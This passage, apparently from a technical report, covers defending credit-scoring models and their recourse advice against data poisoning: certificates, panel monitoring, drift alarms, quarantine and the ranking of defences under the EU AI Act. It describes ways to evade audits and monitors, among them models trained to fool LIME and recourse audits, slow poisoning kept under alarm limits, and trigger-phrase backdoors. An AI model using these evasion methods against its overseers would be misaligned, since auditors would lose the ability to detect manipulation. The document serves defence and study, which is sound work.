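Here $g_i$ is record $i$'s gradient, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $\beta(x')$ measures how the score responds to each parameter. The estimated effects add up, so the worst case is the sum of the $k$ most harmful ones. For linear models and others that meet certain conditions, Krishna and colleagues prove that their advice stays valid and that the extra cost is at most proportional to $k/n$.

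The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which ignores how records interact. Their method includes a safety margin to absorb the error, but they set it to zero in their experiments. Coordinated attacks are hard for any method that adds up the effects of individual records. In the earlier screening example, the three planted defaults hardly moved the threshold individually but moved it a long way together.

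The method also protects the validity of advice but doesn't limit the effort it requires. Planted defaults usually raise the approval threshold, so they mainly harm applicants by requiring unnecessary effort, and removing them tends to make existing advice easier to satisfy. A lender could instead look for the nearest point that the model would approve after removing *some* set of $k$ records. That would estimate the lower end of the bracket without splitting the data, though again nobody seems to have tried it.

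Testing with random deletions is a poor substitute for this worst-case calculation. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) reports that linear models were more vulnerable to worst-case deletions but slightly more robust to random ones. A lender that tests its advice by leaving out random records could therefore pick the model that is easier to attack.

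When training data arrive over time, an attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next records accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the long-run average damage from such an attacker, assuming each new record has a fixed chance of being poisoned. So far their bounds cover estimating averages and linear classifiers. The voting certificate also holds against an attacker who adapts, as long as the number of false records in the data never exceeds the budget, because it covers every possible choice of those records.

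Legitimate new records also count toward the limit of $k$ changes. The certificate applies only to two data sets that differ in at most $k$ records, and a lender that adds 5,000 new loans before the applicant returns has changed far more than that. The current votes then can't certify the next model's decision, so the lender has to check the advice again after refitting.

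## Checking recourse after each retraining

A lender that refits its model every month may also change what refused applicants have to do to get a loan. Before releasing a new model, it can recompute the cost of recourse for a fixed set of people and check whether it has changed more than an ordinary refit would explain. The lender is looking for poison that someone else may have planted, unlike in the one-off exposure test, where it plants the poison itself. Nobody seems to have tried this check against poisoned recourse, so the procedure below is a proposal and its numbers are invented.

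### A fixed panel of refused applicants

The lender picks a panel of 400 refused applicants at random and stores their features outside the training database, so that an attacker who can edit training records can't edit the panel. It also fits a reference model using only records it trusts, such as loans it has verified or those from before it took on a new supplier.

For each new model, the lender runs the same generator on the panel, with the same settings and distance measure. It records a distance of zero for anyone the new model approves and lists people with no route to approval separately. The lender then compares the panel's mean distance with the mean under the reference model.

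The mean will differ a little even on clean data. To measure this variation, the lender refits the reference model perhaps 20 times with different random seeds and different samples of trusted records. Changing only the seeds would understate the variation, because a real release also uses new records.

Suppose these clean refits give a mean panel cost of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lender sets its alarm three standard deviations higher, at 1.15. If poison adds 0.5 to everyone's cost, the mean rises to 1.50 and the lender holds the release. If it adds 0.5 to only one person's cost, the mean rises by 0.5/400 = 0.00125 and the model passes. An attack that adds 0.5 per person would have to affect 120 of the 400 people to raise the mean to 1.15.

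The lender should therefore look at each group separately. In the table, each group's mean has a standard deviation of 0.10 across clean refits, so its limits are 0.70 and 1.30.

| Attack | Panel mean | Overall alarm | Group check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 for everyone | 1.50 | hold | hold |
| Adds 0.5 for a group of 40 | 1.05 | pass | hold, group mean 1.50 |
| Adds 0.5 for one half and subtracts 0.5 for the other | 1.00 | pass | hold, group means 1.50 and 0.50 |
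| Adds 0.5 for one person in a group of 40 | 1.00125 | pass | pass, group mean 1.0125 |

The lower limit matters because poison can also make advice too easy, and that advice may fail once the lender removes the bad records.

To find an attack on one person, the lender has to compare each person's cost with that person's own range. If an individual's cost varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.10, a limit of three standard deviations would produce about one false alarm every two releases in a panel of 400. A limit of four would produce about one every 80 releases and, at 0.40, would still be low enough to detect a rise of 0.5. But 20 refits are too few to estimate the rate of such rare events reliably, so the lender should review flagged people by hand instead of holding the release automatically.

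The target also has to be on the panel. If the lender has refused 40,000 people, a random panel of 400 has a 1% chance of including any given person. It makes more sense to run the individual check on everyone who holds unexpired advice. That would also show whether the new model rejects a point that the lender told somebody to reach, where an attacker might plant a mislabelled record.

### Slow poisoning and a changing economy

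The reference model must not simply be last month's release. Suppose the lender does use last month's release, and holds a model only if the panel mean has risen by more than 0.15 since then. An attacker who adds 0.10 a month passes every time, and after five months the mean is 1.50. Against a fixed reference of 1.00, the same attack passes at 1.10 in the first month and triggers the alarm at 1.20 in the second. (Random variation would blur these dates slightly.)

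An attacker who stops at 1.14 never triggers the alarm. The lender can look for such an attack by averaging the means from several releases, since without poisoning they should fall on both sides of 1.00. Successive releases share most of their training records, though, so nine of them provide much less evidence than nine independent refits.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simulated control tasks, a distant setting. For every detector tested, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve as the drift grew stronger, so weak drift mostly went undetected. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the controller collapsed within 25 steps at one drift setting, and no detector fired.

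A fixed reference, by contrast, goes out of date. A recession that justifies raising the threshold from 5 to 5.5 could raise the panel mean from 1.00 to 1.50, just as the global attack did. Economic changes like this will probably cause most false alarms. If variation is normally distributed and releases are monthly, a clean model would exceed a limit of three standard deviations by chance only about once in 60 years.

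To tell an economic change from poisoned data, the lender can fit a second reference model to recent loans that it has verified itself. If that model also gives a mean near 1.50, the economy is the likelier explanation. If the mean stays near 1.00, the unverified records are worth investigating. Neither verification nor an audit will expose borrowers whom an attacker recruited to default. The lender also needs a deadline for the investigation, because a recession makes the old, more lenient model expensive to keep.

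Because the panel's features never change, the lender avoids the false alarms that come from comparing new data with old. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, divided payment transactions into a training period and four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features showed a statistically significant shift, yet tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. With samples that large, even tiny shifts are significant. A lender that held back a release whenever applicants' features shifted would hold back nearly every release.

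The published method closest to a panel check may be the one in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025). It finds a few changes that each work for a whole cluster of people, then compares these before and after a shift in the data to show how the decision boundary moved. This could help a lender understand an alarm, but it is less suited to raising one, because the comparison starts only after something else has detected drift, and recourse poison may leave predictive performance almost unchanged.

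### Explanation drift as an alarm

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested whether changes in a model's explanations reveal poisoning that its predictions do not. Their model reads a message from one of eleven Telegram channels and predicts whether people will forward it widely. The attacker plants a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages, then adds it to other messages so that the model predicts they will be widely forwarded too.

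They tracked accuracy, *conformal coverage* and *explanation drift*. A conformal method returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and coverage is how often that set contains the true label. The target was 90%. Explanation drift compares the weights the model gives to each feature with those in a clean reference. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction.

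| Share of the class with the planted phrase | Accuracy | Coverage | Explanation drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.150 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.88 |

Coverage barely changed, and accuracy improved because the validation messages also contained the phrase, which made the task easier. Explanation drift was the only measure that worsened steadily as the attack grew stronger, and its correlation with attack success was 0.79.

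That correlation comes from five points, one of them without an attack. Drift would also have been a poor way to detect the attack. Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for drift at 0.20, which even the strongest attack didn't reach. At a share of 15%, the attack succeeded two times in three, while drift had risen by only 0.007. Clean models trained on less data drifted as much or more, with values of 0.18 for 2,400 messages and 0.33 for 300. A lender using this limit would have approved every poisoned model and held back some clean ones.

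If a feature is zero in every record available for testing, two models that differ only in the weight they give it make identical predictions on those records, so no measure computed from the predictions can distinguish them. Finding the difference requires inspecting the weights or testing the models on inputs where the feature is not zero. Looking at explanations isn't always enough either. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data, the attack reached 100% success, and explanations computed on clean messages showed no sign of it.

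For recourse too, steady accuracy and coverage don't show that advice is sound. The drift measure is poorly suited to recourse because it describes attributions (how much each feature counts), and recourse also depends on where the boundary lies. The lender's score is income plus savings minus 5. If poison changes the 5 to 5.5, the applicant at (2, 2) needs a total change of 1.5 instead of 1, but the drift is exactly 0 because the weights are the same. If poison instead lowers the weight on savings from 1 to 0.8, the applicant needs a change of 1.4 and the drift is about 0.006. The panel measures these increases in the required change directly.

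A panel may also reveal a weight on an unused feature, since a counterfactual search tries feature values that nobody in the data has. If the search is allowed to change that feature, it could find a suspiciously short route to approval, and the panel mean would fall. This is untested, but it is another reason to set a lower limit on the mean.

A dishonest model owner can defeat alarms that rely on explanations. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that judged defendants purely by race and hid this from LIME, which explains a prediction by testing artificial records near the real one. A second classifier recognised the artificial records and gave harmless answers for them. LIME emphasised irrelevant features every time, while the decisions about real people still depended on race.

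### How a model can deceive an audit of recourse

The longer work by Slack and colleagues on counterfactuals concerns the dishonest owner described earlier, who makes recourse look equally difficult on average for two groups when an auditor checks, but can secretly make it much easier for one. In their example, the generator gives a male applicant far less demanding advice if his age is first changed by half a year.

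The attack works because many generators, including Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and prototype-guided search, usually start at the applicant's record and improve the answer step by step. With a complicated model, such a search can stop at a solution that is better than any nearby but much worse than one further away. The owner trains the model so that a search from the true record stops at a solution far from that record, while a search from the slightly altered record finds a close one.

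Training has two stages. The first learns a small change $\delta$ together with a model that is accurate and approves members of the favoured group once $\delta$ is added to their records. The second fixes $\delta$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A_\theta(x+\delta))\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prot}}\big[d(x, A_\theta(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A_\theta(x))\big]\Big)^2$$

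where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $A_\theta$ the generator and $d$ the cost. The averages cover refused members of the favoured and protected groups. The middle term makes recourse cheap after the secret change, and the last makes the two groups look equal without it.

Slack and colleagues trained neural networks this way on two datasets, German Credit and Communities and Crime. The table gives the average costs for the second, where the protected group was majority-Black communities.

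| Generator | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group, after the secret change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Wachter and colleagues, sparse version | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototype-guided search | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

The manipulated networks were 78% to 81% accurate, against 81% for an unmodified network, so the auditor could hardly have detected the manipulation from accuracy. The auditor might have detected it from the gap under DiCE, where the protected group's recourse cost was 16% higher. With Wachter and colleagues' generator, the two groups' costs on an unmodified network were 22.70 and 19.11, so the manipulation made the groups look equal partly by raising the apparent cost for both.

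An audit with one generator measures the size of the change that generator found, which can be far larger than the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Equal results for two groups therefore don't prove that they have equally good options. An auditor could add a generator that works differently, such as FACE, which doesn't search step by step and which Slack and colleagues place outside the family they attacked. They also call for generators that can guarantee finding the smallest change.

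Slack and colleagues tested three mitigations on Communities and Crime, mainly with Wachter and colleagues' generator. Starting the search from a randomly perturbed record cut the cost reduction from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. A completely random start cut it to 4.3 times, and starting from the average approved record cut it only to 16.9 times. The manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75% when the search used random perturbation. This looks like a disadvantage for the manipulator, because changing only the search leaves an unmanipulated model the same, though Slack and colleagues count it as a drawback of the mitigation.

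Limiting the search to fewer features also weakened the attack, with little effect on accuracy. Using a quarter as many model parameters weakened it too, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

The manipulation assumes that the model's owner knows which generator the auditor uses. That is plausible if audit methods are public, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard tests are. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a manipulation designed for one generator would also work against another, and whether it would work on decision trees.

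The attack requires control of training because the owner puts the generator's output into the training objective and calculates how each parameter affects it. Someone who can only add records to an honest lender's data controls neither the objective nor the parameters. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that poisoned records can produce the same deception.

After a harmless refit, the search for a counterfactual may stop at a different point and report a much higher recourse cost. Before concluding that the data were poisoned, the lender should rerun the flagged applicants in its panel from several starting points and with a second generator. If only one generator's costs have risen, the problem may be in the search.

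### Responding to an alarm

The lender keeps the previous model in service while it investigates. If the suspect model is already live, the lender rolls back to the last version that passed, which requires having kept that version with its training records and random seeds. Poison added gradually may have affected the older version too, so the lender should check it against the fixed reference before relying on it.

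The lender next needs to find out which data source caused the rise. It refits the model without each supplier's new records in turn and recomputes the panel mean. Suppose the mean is 1.50 with all the records, 1.48 without the first supplier's, 1.49 without the second's and 1.04 without the third's. The lender then quarantines all the new records from the third supplier, including those that look normal. If no single removal lowers the mean much, two suppliers may have sent similar poisoned records, and the lender should try removing suppliers in pairs.

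Quarantining a whole source loses honest records, but picking out individual poisoned records is unreliable. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even advanced methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data couldn't reliably link a poisoned prediction to particular subsets. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if some poison stays in the data, refitting can bring the attack back. Partial removal can even start an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds records that have little effect together, then asks for some of them to be deleted so that the rest take effect.

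The lender should then retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without fully retraining it. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods currently offer "limited benefit over retraining". A typical credit model is quick to retrain anyway. The new model has to pass the panel check like any other.

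Removing poisoned records can invalidate advice that people are already following. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* reports that, for linear models on law school and home equity data, removing five records invalidated up to 95% of the advice. Those records were chosen to do the most damage, and random removals invalidated much less. A quarantine's effect falls somewhere in between, since the lender doesn't choose records to cause damage but may remove thousands that all shift the model in the same direction.

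The lender therefore needs to log every piece of advice, with the person's features, the advised change, the date and the model version. Ozechi likewise recommends tying explanations to the model that produced them. In Ozechi's tests, explanations from an older model were consistently less faithful to a retrained model's decisions than new ones. With this log, the lender can run all earlier advice through the clean model and sort people by what it needs to tell them. In the table, the clean threshold is 5.

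| Poisoned threshold | Applicant's total now | Total advised | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | approve now |
| 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | explain that 5 is enough |
| 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | correct the advice to 5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5, after following the advice | 4.5 | honour the advice, or ask for another 0.5 |

A check that looks only for invalid advice would miss the second applicant, whose advice still works but requires 0.5 more than necessary. Honouring the advice in the last row means lending to someone the clean model rates as too risky. The lender can limit the loss from such loans because it can count these applicants in the log.

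Advice also has to be reissued after ordinary updates. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) gave advice once and then kept updating the model on artificial data whose true boundary moved gradually. In the worst case, only 29% of the original advice remained valid, even though it came from RobX, a generator designed to withstand model changes. They retired advice if the person already qualified. Otherwise, they repaired it in small steps whenever the model rejected it or gave it less than a 60% chance of success. Repair kept at least 95% of the advice valid on average in every setting.

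After an attack, generating new advice is safer than repairing the old advice. The repairs move advice towards recent records with the wanted outcome, and a poisoner may have supplied those records. Repaired advice can also require larger changes than necessary. In the worst case, it was about twice as far from the person's original record as the closest approved record was. If someone has already acted on the earlier advice, the lender should start the new search from their current features, so that the new advice covers only the changes they still need to make.

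## Deciding which defence to build first

A lender with a small team has to build its defences one at a time, and no published experiment has compared how well they protect recourse from poisoned data. Artelt and colleagues call for both more robust counterfactual generators and defences against manipulated data, without ranking them. Other researchers prefer one approach to another, but mostly for protecting predictions or language models. The best order also depends on the lender, especially on how an attacker could get false records into its data.

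### The arguments for each defence

Controls on the training data act before anyone receives bad advice. They also protect predictions, since the model never learns from records the lender keeps out. Draganov and colleagues note that catching an attack at this stage also avoids a costly training run. A credit model may train in seconds, so the bigger benefit is that no applicant spends six months working towards an inflated target. However, the screens tested on this poison missed most of it. Leaving out a whole source avoids that problem, since the lender doesn't have to separate the source's good records from its bad ones.

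Bena and colleagues prefer robust training to deleting or relabelling suspicious records, because a filter that mistakes honest records for poison can itself do harm. Their defender trains as if the data contain poison, without knowing whether they do or how much. On the Spambase emails, with at least 6% of the records poisoned, their best method achieved 58.5% of the improvement that an idealised version got from knowing exactly which labels were false, compared with 34% for assigning records by a hash. Not having to find the poison is an advantage, but the improvement itself was small, at 0.047 in recall.

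A new counterfactual generator is quick to deploy because the model stays the same. It may also be the only option for a lender that buys its scores from a credit agency and cannot control the agency's training data. But if the agency's model is already poisoned, no generator can find valid advice that takes less effort to carry out than the poisoned boundary requires. The case for changing the generator is therefore much stronger for keeping advice valid than for limiting the effort it takes.

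Certificates have a different advantage, which is that they hold no matter what the attacker knows, as long as the false records stay within the budget. An attacker can study a screen, a training method or an alarm and design poison to get past it. How much this matters depends on who the attackers are. Bena and colleagues test simple label changes by an attacker who ignores the defence, and they justify this with a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency that most attacks are unsophisticated but still do damage. If that is true of lending, cheaper defences would stop most attacks. If the likely attacker is a data supplier who knows the lender's systems well, this assumption is a poor guide.

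Certification can also require far more models than work best in practice. Bena and colleagues got their largest improvements with nine models against one attack and 15 against another, and adding more worsened the results because each model had less data. They note that some certified ensembles need more than 1,000 models. Nine models can certify a decision against at most four false records, and only if each record is assigned independently of the others, which their method doesn't do.

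The argument for monitoring is that every other defence can fail without anyone noticing. A panel check measures what applicants have to do, so it can catch a large attack however the poison got in. Similarly, Draganov and colleagues found that auditing language models after training sometimes revealed attacks that had survived the data filters. The audits did worse when the planted behaviour needed a password to trigger it, and a panel can likewise miss poison that affects only one applicant.

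### What each defence covers and costs

The table combines results from different datasets and attacks, so it can't rank the defences. The figures for monitoring are the ones proposed earlier.

| Defence | Harm addressed | Largest budget covered | Clean premium | Effect on accuracy | Computing cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a source | higher costs, invalid advice, group gaps, wrong predictions | every record from that source | usually small, may be negative | small, unless the source covers a distinct group | one refit | untested on poisoned recourse |
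| Screening records | the same | none reliably | may be positive or negative | depends on which honest records it removes | low | poisoned recourse, where both outlier detectors did badly (Artelt and colleagues) |
| Robust training | a moved boundary | 11% flipped labels in tests, with no guarantee | higher with adversarial training, otherwise mostly unmeasured | from a slight gain to a severe loss with private training | about 6.2 seconds, against 0.087 for a single decision tree (Bena and colleagues) | poisoned predictions |
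| Robust generator | advice that later becomes invalid | 10% randomly flipped labels in tests | 19% to 62% with BetaRCE | none | up to 32 extra models for BetaRCE | retrained models, mostly on unpoisoned data |
| Certificate by voting | invalid advice, and a limit on cost inflation | fewer than half as many records as models | unmeasured | falls as each model gets less data | one model per part | poisoned predictions, mostly on images |
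| Monitoring | large rises in cost, wider group gaps | depends on the effect of the records, not their number | none | none | about 20 clean refits, then one panel run per release | untested |

If attacks are rare, the clean premium should count for a lot, because every applicant pays it. Let $q$ be the probability of an attack, $I_0$ the cost inflation without the defence, $I$ the inflation with it and $\pi$ the premium. The defence lowers the average cost of recourse only if

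$$\pi < q\,(I_0 - I)$$

Suppose recourse costs 1 on clean data, an attack would add 0.5, and the chance of an attack is 5%. Attacks then add 0.025 to the average cost, so even a defence that stops them completely lowers that average only if its premium is below 0.025. BetaRCE's smallest premium in the table is 0.19. Poisoning alone would therefore rarely justify a robust generator, though ordinary retraining might justify one.

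### A lender with 200 doubtful records

Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, 200 of them from an outside broker it doesn't fully trust. The broker could have falsified up to all 200, or 2% of the data. The smallest share that Artelt and colleagues tested was 5%, so their results don't show how much harm this could do.

The lender can exclude the broker's data and train on the other 9,800 records. Random error would rise by about 1%, assuming it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. The resulting model is the same whatever the broker sent, so this protects against an adaptive broker as well as a careless one. The lender also has to exclude the broker's records from the generator, because otherwise nearest-sample search and FACE could still direct applicants to them.

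Excluding the broker's records does more harm if its borrowers are unusual. If 150 of them are the only self-employed people in the data, excluding them would leave the model with no data on how self-employed people repay. The lender could instead check all 200 records against bank statements. At half an hour each, that would take 100 hours, which is feasible, but checking 10,000 records this way would not be.

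**Certifying against 200 records.** Partition aggregation would need at least 401 models, each trained on about 25 records. This has the same problem as the earlier split into 201 parts, because certified advice needs every vote. If a fifth of all borrowers defaulted, there is about a 78% chance that at least one model's training data contains no defaults. Every applicant's clean cost would then have no useful lower limit.

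Assigning records by supplier would put all the broker's records in one of five parts, so they could affect only one vote. But training a single model without the broker's records gives the same protection with less work, and it loses little because the broker's honest records would have affected only one vote anyway.

If the lender chooses monitoring, it keeps the broker's records and checks the panel before each release. It tests this defence by planting 200 poisoned records in a copy of its data. If the panel mean rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the alarm, which is set at 1.15, would miss the attack.

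Because the lender knows which source it doubts, it can run a more sensitive check. It fits the model with and without the broker's records, using the same random seeds, and compares the panel means. It also repeats the comparison many times, removing 200 random internal records instead, to see how much a harmless removal moves the mean. If those removals typically move the mean by 0.01 and removing the broker's records moves it by 0.10, the broker's records have an unusual effect, though they may still be honest records of unusual borrowers.

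For this lender, exclusion comes first. It is nearly free and is the only one of the three options that fully removes the broker's influence without weakening the model much. Monitoring comes next, in case the threat extends beyond the broker, and certification against 200 records comes last.

The order changes if the attacker can also relabel internal records. Excluding the broker then leaves 9,800 records with doubtful labels, and an attacker who can change 200 of those labels doesn't need the broker. Monitoring now comes first because it covers both routes, but its reference model needs labels that the attacker can't edit, perhaps a subset that staff have matched to payments in the bank's ledger. Excluding the broker is still worth doing, since the bank loses so little by it.

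Certification can help here if the lender accepts a guarantee against fewer changed labels. To cover 20 changed labels, the lender could train 81 models on about 121 records each and give advice that at least 61 of them approve. If its exposure test shows that 20 changed labels are enough to trigger the panel alarm, the certificate covers smaller attacks and the alarm catches larger ones. This combination works only for attacks like those tested. An adaptive attacker might change 30 labels in a way that keeps the panel mean at 1.14.

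An attacker who wants to harm only one applicant might need just a few records, as Alparslan's results on single predictions suggest. If the attacker can add records only through the broker, exclusion is still the first defence to build. But the records could come from any source, and they would barely move the panel mean. Certification becomes practical in this case, because covering five records takes only 21 models, each trained on about 470 records, and advice that at least 16 of the models approve.

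Certification is then probably the defence to build first, though the choice is close. The lender could instead compare each refused applicant's cost with that person's normal range, which takes fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. But with a limit of 0.40, an attacker could still add 0.39 to the target's cost without triggering an alarm. If models trained on 470 records are much less accurate than one trained on all the data, these individual checks are the better choice. Excluding the broker comes last because it doesn't stop false records from other sources.

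| What the attacker can do | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify only the broker's records | exclude the broker | monitor | certify against 200 records |
| Relabel internal records too | monitor against verified labels | exclude the broker | certify against 20 labels |
| Target one applicant with a few records from any source | certify against five records | check individual applicants | exclude the broker |

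### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act may limit which defences a lender can leave out, though it doesn't rank them. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning "where appropriate". They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a defence that lowers accuracy changes the figure they declare.

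The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as examples. It excludes a separate tool that tells applicants how their answers may affect their chance of approval, provided that the tool plays no part in the scoring. A stand-alone counterfactual generator may therefore fall outside Article 15 even though the scoring model behind it doesn't. This classification could still change, because the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines for it until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

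This gives a lender a legal reason to protect its data and model before its generator. Excluding a source helps prevent poisoning, and monitoring helps detect it. Telling applicants to aim a little higher does neither, and the model would go on making decisions from poisoned data. Lenders may eventually get more detailed guidance from a draft European standard that covers organisational and technical measures against data poisoning (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

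Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision can also ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides the same right. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or advice on how to get a better decision. A lender could describe a poisoned model's decision accurately, and perhaps satisfy the article, while the applicant still has to make bigger changes to get a better decision than they would have without the poisoning.

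The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI, including Article 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. For AI that is high-risk because of EU product rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026).

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the amendment didn't postpone it. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant could use the right before then. The Act covers private lenders' high-risk systems already in service by that date only if their design later changes significantly, and a monthly refit on new records may not count.

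### An experiment that could settle the order

A fair comparison would test all the defences against the same attacks. German Credit would allow a comparison with Artelt and colleagues' results, but it is too small to use alone, since 0.1% of an 800-person training fold is less than one record. The experimenters could add home equity records and Give Me Some Credit, which researchers already use to study recourse. These datasets don't include the supplier of each record, so the experimenters would have to assign honest records to invented suppliers before testing exclusion.

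The experiments would poison 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training records, both by inserting new records and by relabelling existing ones. Separate attacks would target everyone, one group and single applicants. The five defences are data controls, robust training, robust generators, certificates and monitoring. The experiments would test each defence alone and in all ten pairs, and would include a run with no defence.

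The choice of which defences to combine matters because one can undermine another. If a lender screens all its records before dividing them among voting models, one planted record can change which honest records the screen removes. Those records may have been meant for many different models, so the planted record could change several votes, and the certificate would no longer hold. Dividing the records first and screening each part separately would fix this, though each screen would have less data.

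Each defence also needs an attacker who knows how it works:

- Against a screen, the attacker discards any record that the screen would flag.
- Against FACE, the attacker adds repaid loans along a longer route to approval.
- Against BetaRCE, the attacker tries to make a few of its 32 models much stricter.
- Against voting, the attacker creates records that the hash sends to the models closest to changing their vote.
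- Against monitoring, the attacker stops just short of the alarm.

The three datasets would need 57,600 poisoned runs, assuming two versions of each attack, one of them adaptive, five random seeds for the attacks on groups and on everyone, and 50 individual targets. At 6.2 seconds per run, the time Bena and colleagues' method took with decision trees, the runs would take about 99 hours. The adaptive attacks would take much longer because each has to try many sets of records before choosing one, but this is still a modest amount of computing for a research group.

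For every run, the experimenters should report cost inflation, clean premium, validity after a refit, the signed gap between groups, and accuracy. They should also publish the cost of recourse before each attack, which is missing from Artelt and colleagues' main table. Comparing defences by inflation alone could lead them to choose the worse one. Suppose recourse costs 1 on clean data with no defence. One defence raises this to 1.5, and poison then adds nothing. Another leaves it at 1, and poison adds 0.3. The first has no inflation, but applicants are better off with the second whether or not an attack happens.

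The ranking may well change with the poisoning budget. A certificate might do best at 0.1% but cover nothing at 10%, where a panel would probably detect the attack. The experimenters should therefore rank the defences separately at each budget, and choose the ranking rule before they see any results.
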